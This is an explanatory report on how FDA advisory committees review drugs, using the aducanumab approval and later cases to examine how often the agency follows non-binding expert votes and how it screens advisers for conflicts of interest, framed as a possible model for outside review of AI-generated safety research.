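# FDA advisory committees, the aducanumab approval, and what non-binding expert review could do for AI-generated safety research

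## How the FDA decides on a drug and where outside advisers come in

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Before some of its harder decisions, it puts the evidence to an advisory committee, a standing panel of outside experts and representatives that gives non-binding advice, usually in public and often by vote. On 7 June 2021 the agency approved aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease, although no member of the committee that reviewed it had accepted the main evidence that it worked (ten voted against, one was uncertain). Three advisers resigned. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) singles out the case among recent controversies over how the FDA uses its committees. The case also bears on how to review AI safety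 research, meaning the experiments, analyses and arguments about whether an AI system is safe. AI systems now do a growing share of this research inside AI companies. Outsiders could review it, and a company might accept their advice more readily than their veto. The FDA has worked under a federal statute on this kind of advice since 1972, and its record may help show what advice without a veto could achieve.

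### Who produces the evidence and who checks it

The company that wants to sell a new drug, called the sponsor, runs the trials; the FDA does not test the drug itself. Before the first human trial, the sponsor must file its existing data and study design with the FDA, which then has 30 days to review them for safety problems, according to the National Academies. If the later trials go well, the sponsor applies to market the drug. Title 21 of the U.S. Code, which contains the drug law, requires the application to include full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works, so the sponsor has to submit trials with bad results as well as good ones.

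FDA staff then review the application in detail. Clinical reviewers, many of them physicians, assess whether the drug helps patients and what harm it does. Statistical reviewers check whether the data support the sponsor's claims. Both groups receive each participant's measurements, not only the group averages, so they can rerun the sponsor's analyses or try different ones, such as leaving out a trial site or changing the assumption about patients who dropped out. Peer reviewers at a scientific journal usually see little more than the manuscript. The statute gives the agency 180 days to act, or longer if the sponsor agrees.

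Reviewers sometimes disagree, as the clinical and statistical reviewers did over aducanumab. The U.S. Code requires a summary review that records such disagreements and how the agency resolved them. A director who disagrees with that summary must write a separate review. Managers can overrule a reviewer, but once a scientific review is final, neither they nor the reviewer may alter it. The agency must publish the summary within 48 hours of approving a drug and, if the active ingredient is new, the wider file within 30 days.

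Formally, the decision belongs to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who delegates it to the FDA. An Associated Press investigation, published by PBS as *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, found that review scientists and their immediate supervisors have traditionally handled nearly all approvals, rather than political appointees and senior leaders. It also found that some people inside the agency were unsure who could legally sign off on drugs under a new voucher program, which promises some drugs a decision in as little as one month. According to an account of the FDA's reply posted by the Office of Rep. Auchincloss (2026), career scientists still do the primary analysis, an internal council of staff and political appointees makes a non-binding recommendation, and the director of the FDA's drug center decides.

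### What counts as enough evidence

A sponsor must supply "substantial evidence" that its drug works. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for sponsors, reproduces the legal definition. The evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, and such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude from it that the drug will do what its label claims. The definition requires only that experts could reach this conclusion, not that most of them do. Still, an official who finds the standard met after a group of experts has rejected the evidence needs to explain why.

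An "adequate and well-controlled" trial has to separate the drug's effect from other reasons patients may seem to get better or worse, such as the natural course of the disease, the placebo effect and the hopes of whoever is doing the measuring. It usually does this with a control group, random assignment, blinding (patients and investigators don't know who got the drug), an outcome defined in advance, and an analysis plan written before anyone sees the results. The effect also has to be large enough to matter to patients, because a big trial can detect a difference too small for anyone to notice.

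The FDA used to require two such trials by default. Since 1997 the law has also allowed one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and in February 2026 two FDA leaders, Prasad and Makary, declared this the new norm in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. The draft guidance followed in June. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the draft changes how the agency means to apply the statute but not the statute itself. The change in practice may be smaller than it sounds, since more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market on a single pivotal trial, according to the trade news site BioPharma Dive. The one-trial route was already open when the FDA reviewed aducanumab.

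The FDA's draft describes two ways for one trial to suffice. The first is when strong supporting evidence already exists, such as good trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or of approved drugs that work by the same mechanism. Without such evidence, the trial has to be highly persuasive by itself. It should enroll a representative population, measure an important outcome, such as death or irreversible harm, lose few patients to follow-up, and give results that are consistent across secondary outcomes and subgroups. The early-phase data that justified running such a trial may then be enough confirmation.

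The draft also warns that the usual statistical threshold may be too lax for a lone trial of a drug that was unlikely to work in the first place. The arithmetic is worth doing. Let p be the probability, before the trial, that the drug works. Let w be the trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) and α its chance of a false positive when the drug does nothing. Then the share of positive trials that are false alarms is

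α(1 − p) / [α(1 − p) + wp].

With the common one-sided α of 0.025 and a power of 90%, just under 3% of positive results are false if half of the drugs that reach this stage work, and 20% are false if only one in ten works. Requiring two independent positive trials cuts that 20% to less than 1%. These inputs are illustrative, but Alzheimer's disease, for which the FDA had approved no new treatment since 2003, looks much closer to the one-in-ten case.

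The word "independent" matters because two trials with the same design can share the same flaw. The draft says that positive results from two different designs may be more persuasive for that reason. It also says that a sound trial that finds no effect, and is precise enough to rule out a meaningful one, could call a positive trial into question unless there is "a clear and compelling explanation for the differences". Aducanumab had two identically designed late-stage trials, one positive at the high dose and the other negative, and much of the later argument was about whether anyone had such an explanation.

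Even substantial evidence of effectiveness doesn't guarantee approval. The FDA must also find that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

### Accelerated approval

Most of the above assumes that a trial measures a clinical endpoint, such as how patients feel or function or how long they live. Measuring these outcomes can take years. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for such a benefit. For aducanumab, the surrogate was amyloid plaque, the protein deposits in the brain that are a defining feature of Alzheimer's disease and are visible on a scan.

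A surrogate can support ordinary approval if research has validated it as a predictor of clinical benefit. If it is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, it can support accelerated approval, a route for drugs that treat serious diseases and should offer a meaningful advantage over existing therapy. The sponsor must then run a confirmatory trial to verify the expected benefit, but doctors can prescribe the drug in the meantime.

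Accelerated approval rests on weaker evidence in an everyday sense, but the legal standard is the same and applies to the drug's effect on a surrogate instead of its clinical benefit. Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, a memo from the head of the FDA's neuroscience office to the committee's chair, sets out the two steps. There must be substantial evidence that the drug changes the surrogate, and that change must be reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. A trial with brain scans can settle the first step fairly clearly. The second is a judgment about the biology of the disease, and experts can disagree about it even when they look at the same scans.

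### The legal status of outside advice

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now part of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, governs outside committees across the federal government. Unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise, agencies may use these committees only for advice, and only the President or a federal officer may decide what to do with that advice. The FDA's own regulations, in Part 14 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, likewise give its Commissioner "sole discretion" over the action to be taken, according to the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*.

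There is a decent argument for this arrangement. Drug law requires an FDA official to make particular findings, and that official answers for them to Congress and the courts, while an adviser who comes in for a day has neither responsibility.

Officials control more than the final decision. Under the *Scope* rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the Commissioner generally decides whether to consult a committee, except under a list of specific provisions. The eCFR's *Meetings of an advisory committee* bars a committee from meeting unless a designated federal employee calls or approves the meeting, approves the agenda and attends, so advisers who are worried about a drug can't convene themselves to discuss it. Advisers have some independence once a meeting is under way. FDA employees who administer the drug law have no vote, and any voting member may file a separate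 report with minority views. Most outside advisers are also subject to federal conflict-of-interest law.

### What happens at a meeting

The FDA announces a meeting in advance and invites written comments. The aducanumab meeting took place online on 6 November 2020. Alzforum (2020), a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, reported that comments received by 23 October would go to the committee. The agency planned to post the background material and recorded presentations by 4 November.

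The main part of that material is the briefing document, a written summary and analysis of the evidence. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends that it be thorough and, where possible, include the questions that members will vote on. Advisers differ most from the agency's reviewers in their reliance on such written material. Committee members don't normally get the patient-level data or rerun analyses, so they work from what the sponsor and the FDA have written and what they already know about the field.

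At an advisory committee meeting, the sponsor first makes the case for its drug, and FDA staff then present their own analysis. An open public hearing follows, in which anyone with an interest can ask to speak, including patients, relatives, doctors, advocacy groups and critics. Alzheimer's Research UK said in a statement published by the Science Media Centre that people with Alzheimer's disease spoke "powerfully and movingly" at the aducanumab meeting about what the condition had done to their lives.

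Next, the committee discusses the FDA's questions. The FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) for aducanumab paired discussion topics with votes, in which members could answer yes, no or uncertain. The FDA's voting guidance recommends questions with few qualifiers and no leading language. It also recommends that members clarify what a question means before the vote and not discuss it during the vote. A chair who wants a vote on another question should first check with the FDA officials present that it is appropriate.

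Members then vote simultaneously, by a show of hands, cards or written ballot. The guidance gives a reason for this: when people vote in turn, the later voters may follow the earlier ones, perhaps without noticing, and a passionate audience could make that worse. The ballot isn't secret. Someone reads out each member's name and vote for the public record, and members may then explain how they voted. Peter Stein, as director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, thought the explanations were the main reason to vote at all. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes Stein as saying that "if you say no, you have to explain why it's no". (Robert Califf, the commissioner at the time, wanted meetings to concentrate less on the vote.)

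After the committee meets, the application goes back to the agency. Under the drug law, the responsible official has 90 days to review the committee's conclusions and notify "the affected persons" of the final decision, or of the reasons it hasn't been made. The official must also document the rationale for the decision, but doesn't have to persuade the advisers or ask them again if the grounds for approval change. The aducanumab decision took seven months, and Dunn's memo to the chair has the same date as the approval.

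## When the FDA consults a committee and how often it follows the vote

No law required the FDA to hold the aducanumab meeting. For most new drugs, the agency chooses whether to consult a committee, and usually it doesn't. Any figure for how often it follows its advisers therefore covers only the questions officials chose to ask them.

### The power not to ask

The main legal constraint came with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Before approving a drug whose active ingredient it has never approved before, the FDA must either refer the drug to an advisory committee or summarize its reasons for not doing so in the action letter, which tells the sponsor of the decision. This duty is light because the provision sets no standard for the reasons and doesn't apply when the agency turns a drug down.

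A year later, in the draft guidance *Convening Advisory Committee Meetings* (FDA, 2008), the agency told staff to consider whether a matter is of great public interest, whether it is controversial, and whether it needs special expertise that a committee could supply. If any of these is true, staff should generally call a meeting. Otherwise they should generally not, because meetings take a lot of time and money. Some of the draft's examples closely resemble the aducanumab case: a first-in-class product, a contested balance of benefit and risk, doubts about a trial's results or its surrogate endpoint, and a serious scientific disagreement among the agency's own staff.

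The draft is not binding, though. The FDA has 31 standing committees and "complete discretion" over whether to convene the drug committees, according to RAPS's *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say* ("adcomm" is short for "advisory committee").

This discretion matters most when officials already know what a committee thinks. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later, as Daval and colleagues recount, the agency authorized that dose without reconvening the committee. Because the committee didn't vote again, statistics on how often the FDA follows committee votes don't count this decision as a disagreement.

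### Fewer meetings

Daval and colleagues counted 409 meetings of the FDA's 18 human drug committees from 2010 to 2021, using the agency's minutes. The yearly total peaked at 50 in 2012 and fell to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. Meetings with a vote on a drug's first approval fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. The drop in total meetings is probably steeper than these figures show, because the researchers counted one long meeting in 2021, with votes on six approved uses of three drugs, as six meetings. Counting it as one reduces the 2021 total to 13.

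Advisory committees held 14 meetings without a regulatory vote in 2011 but only one in 2021. Advisers used these meetings to discuss matters such as how to design trials for a class of drugs.

An earlier study, by Daval, Sarpatwari and Kesselheim, measured the share of FDA-approved drugs that had gone to a committee before approval. Craven (2022) reports in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that the share was 59% in 2011 and 6% in 2021. Aducanumab was among the drugs approved in 2021 that had gone to a committee. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, gives the study's figure for 2010 as 55%. Over the whole study period, committees reviewed 114 of 482 new drugs, or 24%.

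Nobody has fully explained the fall. Daval and colleagues suggest that the agency may have become more selective, that preparing a meeting is expensive, and that officials may rely more on internal reviews or on experts from industry. They doubt that the pandemic's disruption of the FDA's work explains much of the fall, since the committees could meet online. The earlier study's researchers wanted the agency to publish specific criteria for referral, so that the public could check each decision against a standard written beforehand.

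### How often the decision matches the vote

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined all 376 FDA committee meetings with a vote from 2008 to 2015, on medical devices as well as drugs. The agency's final action matched the recommendation 78% of the time. The FDA was more restrictive than the committee in three quarters of the disagreements and less restrictive in the rest. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided, and more common on safety questions than on approvals. The researchers found no link between disagreement and media coverage, advisers' conflicts of interest or what members of the public said at the meeting.

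Daval and colleagues, who looked only at human drugs, found more agreement and the opposite pattern of disagreement. They compared 298 votes with what the FDA had done by 30 November 2022, and 262 (88%) matched. The rate was about the same for first approvals, new uses of approved drugs and safety measures. When the agency departed from a vote on a first approval, it mostly approved a drug the committee had voted against.

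So is the FDA stricter than its advisers or more lenient? For first approvals, the answer depends on when one looks.

| Votes on first approvals (Daval and colleagues) | One year after the vote | On 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive vote, drug approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Negative vote, drug not approved | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements with the FDA stricter | 22 | 5 |
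| Disagreements with the FDA more lenient | 8 | 20 |

The last two rows follow from the others by subtraction. The later totals are smaller because they exclude eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced. One year after the vote, the FDA was stricter than the committee in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73%. This is very close to the three quarters that Zhang and colleagues found, also with a one-year follow-up. By November 2022, the FDA was more lenient in 20 of 25 disagreements, or 80%.

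The reversal occurs because this kind of count treats an approved drug as approved permanently, while an unapproved drug can still win approval later. Longer follow-up can therefore only raise agreement with positive votes and lower agreement with negative ones. Neither study is wrong about who is stricter, but a reader who sees only one will probably draw the wrong conclusion.

Of the 66 drugs with a negative first vote, 26 eventually reached the market, 18 of them more than a year after the vote. These approvals didn't necessarily disregard the committee's advice, because new evidence may have settled its doubts in many cases. But the FDA rarely checked this with the committee. Only six of the 26 drugs went back for a second vote, and all six won it.

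The FDA's approval of pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer counts as a disagreement in the data, although the agency did roughly what its advisers recommended. They had voted to defer a decision until a trial reported, and the FDA approved the new use after it did, without calling the committee back. It's harder to say the FDA followed the committee's advice on selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma. The committee voted 8–5 to wait for trial results, but the FDA approved the drug before they were available. According to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, critics pointed to the drug's toxicity, including an 8.9% rate of fatal adverse events attributed to it.

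A negative vote is often followed by delay rather than a final refusal. Among drugs that the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. For a company with one product and limited cash, a delay of nearly two years may be as bad as a refusal. At any given time, a drug with a positive vote was about nine times as likely to gain approval as one with a negative vote (hazard ratio 9.42, 95% confidence interval 5.99 to 14.80).

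The 88% should also be compared with how often a guess of "approved" would have been right. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 162 of the 207 drugs in the right-hand column, so guessing "approved" every time would have been right for about 78% of them. The committees' votes matched the outcome for 182 drugs, only 20 more.

### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

Even if the FDA had agreed with its committees every time, it might have been following their advice or reaching the same conclusions independently. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, looked for research that could help distinguish these possibilities. They screened more than 10,000 records for studies of what influences the FDA besides trial data, and kept 15. The most consistent finding was close agreement between committees and the agency.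 Forrest, Lodge and colleagues think so few studies exist because influence is hard to demonstrate.

Daval and colleagues give three possible explanations for the agreement: the advisers persuade the agency, they predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency arranges the meeting to get the answer it wants.

Advisers' votes can predict the FDA's decisions without any special insight, because the advisers and the FDA's reviewers consider the same trials, and the advisers read the reviewers' analysis before they vote. If the evidence is clearly good or clearly bad, everyone will tend to see it. This could also be why the FDA agrees more often with united committees than with divided ones. A unanimous vote may carry more weight with officials, but it may just be a sign of an easy case.

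The choice of which drugs go to a committee can raise the agreement rate too. Suppose outside experts and the FDA disagree about 20 of 100 drugs. If all 100 go to committees, the agreement rate is 80%. If officials foresee ten of the disagreements and don't hold those meetings, the rate rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%, even though the advisers have no more influence. Selection can also lower the rate. If the FDA consults committees mainly about its hardest cases, disagreement should be more common, and an 88% agreement rate would be fairly impressive. The published rates can't show which effect is larger, because nobody knows how committees would have voted on the drugs they never saw.

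Committees usually vote on whether the FDA should approve a drug or whether its benefits outweigh its risks, according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). But the wording of the question varies a lot, and Daval and colleagues warn that it may affect the votes. It also affects how researchers count them. When a committee voted several times at one meeting, Daval and colleagues recorded a positive result if the committee supported any use of the drug in at least one vote. They would count a result as positive even if the committee backed the drug for a few very sick patients and opposed it for everyone else.

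In RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations*, Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, offers a different explanation for the lopsided outcomes. Kanter suggests that the agency is really asking, "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" If so, a negative vote is a list of problems for the sponsor to fix. This explanation fits the long waits and eventual approvals fairly well, though it makes the committee's role more about giving advice than judging the drug.

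A vote can also be useful beyond informing the officials who decide, in ways that agreement rates would not measure. Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer center, said that companies tend to hear "what they want to hear" from the review team and that a vote gives clarity (Eglovitch 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*). Daval and colleagues note that the agency also cited supportive votes in public when it authorized COVID-19 vaccines for young children and when it moved to withdraw Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth.

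### Eteplirsen, AMX0035 and MDMA

Individual cases show how these decisions are made better than the averages do. In 2016 a committee considered eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that progressively destroys the muscles. The sponsor, Sarepta, had a very small trial and evidence of a slight rise in dystrophin, the protein that patients lack. Families campaigned hard for approval. The committee voted 7–6 that Sarepta hadn't shown a rise large enough to be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The FDA's scientific reviewers also opposed approval. Janet Woodcock, who directed the agency's drug center and had the authority to decide, overruled them and granted accelerated approval. Forrest and colleagues note that she had raised the concern that a rejection could threaten Sarepta's financial viability.

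The FDA handled AMX0035, Amylyx's drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, differently. In March 2022 a committee voted 6–4 that the evidence, mainly one mid-sized trial, didn't establish that the drug worked. The agency extended its review, received further analyses and brought the committee back in September. The committee then voted 7–2 in favor, and the FDA approved the drug later that month. At the second meeting, Amylyx had said it would withdraw the drug if a larger ongoing trial failed. That trial failed in March 2024, and the company took the drug off the market.

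Asking the committee again about AMX0035 could be seen as good practice, and the FDA had rarely done it between 2010 and 2021. The case also shows how the statistics can mislead. The method of Daval and colleagues would replace the first vote with the second and count AMX0035 as a positive vote that the FDA followed. It would leave out the committee's original doubts, which turned out to be right.

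In June 2024 another committee reviewed MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, from Lykos Therapeutics. It voted 9–2 that the data didn't show the treatment to be effective and 10–1 that the benefits didn't outweigh the risks. The FDA turned the application down in August and asked for another late-stage trial. Although this decision matched the votes, the committee probably didn't change the agency's mind. The FDA's own briefing document had already raised one of the main problems, which was that most participants could tell whether they had taken MDMA or a placebo, so their hopes for the treatment could have affected the results. The committee may have strengthened the agency's resolve or made an unpopular rejection easier to defend.

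### The retreat of 2025

Marty Makary once strongly supported the advisory committees. In early 2022, when the FDA approved COVID-19 boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without consulting its vaccine advisers, he called it "a slap in the face to science". By September 2025 Makary was the FDA commissioner, and George Tidmarsh, the head of the agency's drug center, was telling industry audiences that the agency "would like to get away" from committee votes on individual drugs.

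KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reported that Tidmarsh thought the meetings took a great deal of work and were useful mainly for showing the public how the agency reasoned. He considered them redundant because the FDA had begun publishing its complete response letters, which tell a company why its product was turned down. He suggested that committees could instead take up broad questions, such as which outcomes a Duchenne trial should measure. This suggestion has some merit, given how few such meetings the FDA was holding by 2021.

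The argument about letters is weaker. Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, pointed out that a letter explains a decision the agency has already made, while a meeting invites comment beforehand. The FDA also doesn't write a rejection letter for a drug it approves, and approvals such as aducanumab's have drawn some of the sharpest criticism of the agency. Robert Califf, the former commissioner who had wanted less emphasis on votes, still called it "extremely useful" for FDA staff to hear other experts before deciding.

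The FDA's practice had already changed. Vinay Prasad, a senior FDA official, cancelled a committee meeting planned for July 2025 on deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne, and the agency later rejected the product. The public could read the FDA's rejection letter and Capricor's reply, but had no independent panel's opinion of either. A committee did meet in May 2025 to consider four cancer applications, but an agency insider told BioSpace (*FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*) that a hiring freeze had kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members who knew the diseases in question.

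BioSpace also reported a tally by the investment bank Jefferies, which counted seven committee meetings in 2025, all before the autumn, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. The FDA went against three of the seven votes (43%), compared with 16% for 2020 to 2024. It approved two drugs after negative votes (Zusduri and Blenrep) and rejected one after a positive vote (SI-6603). The increase could be due to chance, since at the old rate three or more disagreements in seven votes would occur about 9% of the time. Jefferies' meeting counts also differ from other series. It counted five meetings for 2020, while Daval and colleagues counted 18, presumably because Jefferies used a narrower definition. Its figures show a drop in 2025, but not the long decline that Daval and colleagues found in the decade before.

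Meanwhile, the FDA tried what it called expert panels, holding two in the summer of 2025, one on antidepressants during pregnancy and one on hormone replacement therapy for menopause. KFF Health News described the members as handpicked scientists who shared Makary's views. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the nonprofit National Center for Health Research and attended the hormone panel, said the public had no chance to review the materials or comment on them. Makary wanted to remove a prominent warning from these hormone products, and most of the panel agreed with him. The panels gave the appearance of outside advice, with much less risk that the FDA would hear advice it didn't want. An advisory committee can also be biased, but its procedures give critics some chance to show it.

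Tidmarsh partly retreated from his September remarks in a later interview and resigned in November 2025, during an inquiry into his personal conduct. Makary resigned in May 2026.

### The committees return in 2026

In July 2026, the FDA's committee on cell and gene therapies considered two products that the agency had previously rejected. The committee voted in favor of one and against the other, and the FDA followed both votes.

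One product was deramiocel, which the committee reviewed a year after the cancelled meeting. Capricor had reapplied with a newer trial, this time to treat a wider set of the disease's effects. The committee voted 9–3 that the data didn't provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. Members objected that the company had changed how it measured its outcomes, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (2026). For example, it had switched from measuring direct changes in the heart's pumping capacity to ranking patients. On 20 November the FDA rejected the therapy again. In an unusual public statement, it alleged "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of blinding and changes to the statistical plan after the fact, as Wu (2026) reports in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*. Capricor stands by its data and says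 both its randomized trials met their main goals.

The agency rejected the product in 2025 without consulting a committee and again in 2026 after consulting one, so the vote may not have changed the result. But the committee put outside experts' objections on the public record four months before the second decision, which makes that rejection harder to dismiss as one official's whim.

The other product was Replimune's RP1, an engineered virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumors. The FDA had turned it down twice. Its main trial had no control group, and about a quarter of the patients responded to RP1 combined with an existing drug. The agency's scientists still had concerns when the committee met (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*), but the members voted 10–3 in Replimune's favor. The FDA granted accelerated approval about a week later, on 6 August.

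This is the clearest recent sign of a committee changing the outcome. The agency had rejected the drug twice and its scientists remained doubtful, but the advisers disagreed with them and the agency approved it. Other factors may also explain the reversal. *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* (Gardner, 2026) credits physicians and patients as well as the advisers with persuading the agency to reconsider, and the commissioner had changed since the spring. The approval also came within about a week of the vote, which suggests that officials had already prepared much of it.

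The question was also narrower than whether to approve the treatment. Members voted on whether the trial's results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful", according to Carey in *Replimune's RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*. A doctor could reasonably say yes and still want a controlled trial before approval. One is under way, with results expected in late 2027.

On 30 September 2026 the FDA began a nationwide search for new committee members, inviting scientists to apply for current and expected vacancies on all its committees, and consumer representatives to apply as well (FDA, 2026, *FDA Launches Nationwide Effort to Expand Scientific Expertise and Consumer Voices to Advisory Committees*). Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, praised the committees' "independent expertise and rigorous scrutiny", a very different view from Tidmarsh's a year earlier. Filling the vacancies doesn't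 commit the FDA to calling meetings, however.

Diamantas has since left too, resigning effective 4 December. Sara Brenner, who ran the agency briefly in early 2025, is the new acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The White House's nominee for the permanent post, Heidi Overton, withdrew in November, and Jeffrey Vacirca is to join as deputy commissioner for drugs (RAPS, *Sara Brenner to return as acting FDA Commissioner*). The top job has changed hands three times in less than two years. Whoever holds it decides when to consult the committees, and very little law constrains that decision.

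## Who sits on a committee and how conflicts of interest are handled

The FDA decides who sits on a committee and when it meets. Each committee has standing members, but the agency chooses about half of the voters separately for each meeting. Before anyone takes part, FDA staff check for financial ties to the product under review.

### The seats

GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes two drug committees whose charters each provide for 11 core voting members, including one who represents consumers. The rest are scientists such as physicians, epidemiologists and statisticians. Core members serve for up to four years. The FDA usually asks the public for nominations, but the health secretary and the FDA commissioner can also appoint people directly. They can remove a member for good cause, including bias that interferes with objective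 advice.

Temporary voting members join for a particular meeting because they know the disease or method under discussion. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that 658 of the 1,315 voters at 88 drug meetings, about half, were temporary. The median panel had 15 voters.

This gives the agency a lot of influence over a panel's makeup, although the study found little sign that temporary members were more compliant. The FDA's later action matched the majority of temporary members 87.5% of the time and the majority of permanent members 80.7% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. When the FDA disagreed with the temporary members, those members had usually favored the drug, but there were only 11 such disagreements.

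Two voting members usually serve as representatives rather than as scientific experts. The law requires a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public. Since 1991 the FDA has also appointed a patient representative, who either has the condition or cares for someone who does.

A drug committee also has an industry representative, who takes part in the discussion but can't vote. This person speaks for drug manufacturers in general, and the law bars anyone from the seat if the matter directly affects their company. Conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to the seat, since its purpose is to represent an interest.

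### How the screening works

Most outside advisers are special government employees, meaning they work for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The FDA pays them for their time, and they are subject to the same criminal conflict-of-interest law as full-time officials.

The FDA screens advisers for conflicts of interest before every meeting, because shares that don't matter when a committee reviews one drug may disqualify an adviser from reviewing another. FDA staff decide on the topic and the expertise they need, then ask each invited member to fill out a confidential disclosure form. It covers investments, jobs, consulting, grants, contracts, patents and paid speaking, as well as the interests of the member's spouse and dependent children. Staff in the agency's ethics office read the forms and rely entirely on what members disclose. Officials told GAO that they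 don't check other sources because they consider those sources unreliable or not directly relevant.

The staff then apply section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which makes it a crime for government employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so the law applies even though the committee's vote isn't binding.

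The law also treats some other people's and organizations' interests as the adviser's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an employer, a prospective employer, and any organization the adviser serves as an officer, director or trustee. For academics, the conflict often comes from the employer. If a university has a contract with the sponsor, a professor there may have a conflict without receiving any of the money or working on the contract. FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014) confirms that the university's interest counts as a conflict when the committee's subject could affect it.

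An adviser with a conflict of interest cannot take part in a meeting unless the FDA grants a waiver. For a special government employee on an advisory committee, the appointing official must certify in writing that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. Section 208 can also allow a waiver if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's work. Until Congress removed it in 2012, the FDA also had a stricter rule of its own, under which a waiver had to be necessary to give the panel "essential expertise".

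In January 2025, the FDA granted a conflict-of-interest waiver to a member of a committee considering an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. The member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. The FDA decided that it needed the member's expertise and that the stock, which made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate, was unlikely to affect the member's advice.

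Title 21 of the U.S. Code requires the FDA to post on its website the type, nature and size of the waived interest, along with its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. If the agency learns of the interest less than 30 days before the meeting, it must post these details as soon as it can and no later than the day of the meeting. Officials also read the disclosure aloud at the start of the meeting.

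Some ties, such as a close relationship with someone at the company, fall short of a legal conflict but would still make a reasonable person doubt an adviser's impartiality. The FDA calls these appearance issues. It can authorize the adviser to take part if the government's interest in having the person there outweighs the doubt. According to GAO, it granted 123 of these authorizations between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. The FDA discloses the conflicts it waives, but it publishes none of these authorizations. Officials say ethics regulations generally prohibit publishing them.

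| June 2018 to September 2024 (GAO) | Meetings | Invitations | Recusals | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous-system drugs committee | 6 | 92 | 7 | 4 |
| Cancer drugs committee | 26 | 673 | 57 | 24 |
| All 17 drug committees outside the opioid reviews | 107 | 2,566 | 123 | 51 |

In these figures, a recusal means an invited member didn't take part because of a potential financial conflict. The nervous-system committee, which reviewed aducanumab, had higher rates of recusals (about 8% of invitations) and waivers (about 4%) than the drug committees overall (5% and 2%), but six meetings are too few to support a firm conclusion.

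It's hard for outsiders to judge whether the FDA applies its tests consistently. The agency used to publish a ten-step procedure for deciding who had a conflict and who could get a waiver. It withdrew the document in 2019 to update it and hadn't published a replacement by March 2026. A 2012 law also requires guidance on how the agency handles disclosed interests that don't disqualify a member. GAO told the FDA to set a deadline and post its current method in the meantime, and the health department agreed.

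### A member who had worked on the trial

David Knopman, a neurologist at the Mayo Clinic, was a member of the nervous-system committee in November 2020 but took no part in the aducanumab meeting. Fierce Biotech's *AdComm exodus* reports that this was because he had been a site investigator for ENGAGE, the negative one of aducanumab's two late-stage trials.

A site investigator recruits patients at one hospital, gives them the drug or placebo under the trial's rules and records what happens. The sponsor normally pays the hospital for this under a contract, so in a case like Knopman's the staff would begin with his employer, Mayo. If Mayo had a continuing financial interest that the FDA's decision could affect, the law would treat that interest as Knopman's, whether or not any of the money reached him. If the contract had ended and no such interest remained, he would still appear to have a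 conflict, since he would be judging a trial he had helped to run. The FDA could then have sought a waiver or an authorization, arguing that few people know the disease and the drug so well. But it could also find other neurologists, which makes it harder to argue that it needed him.

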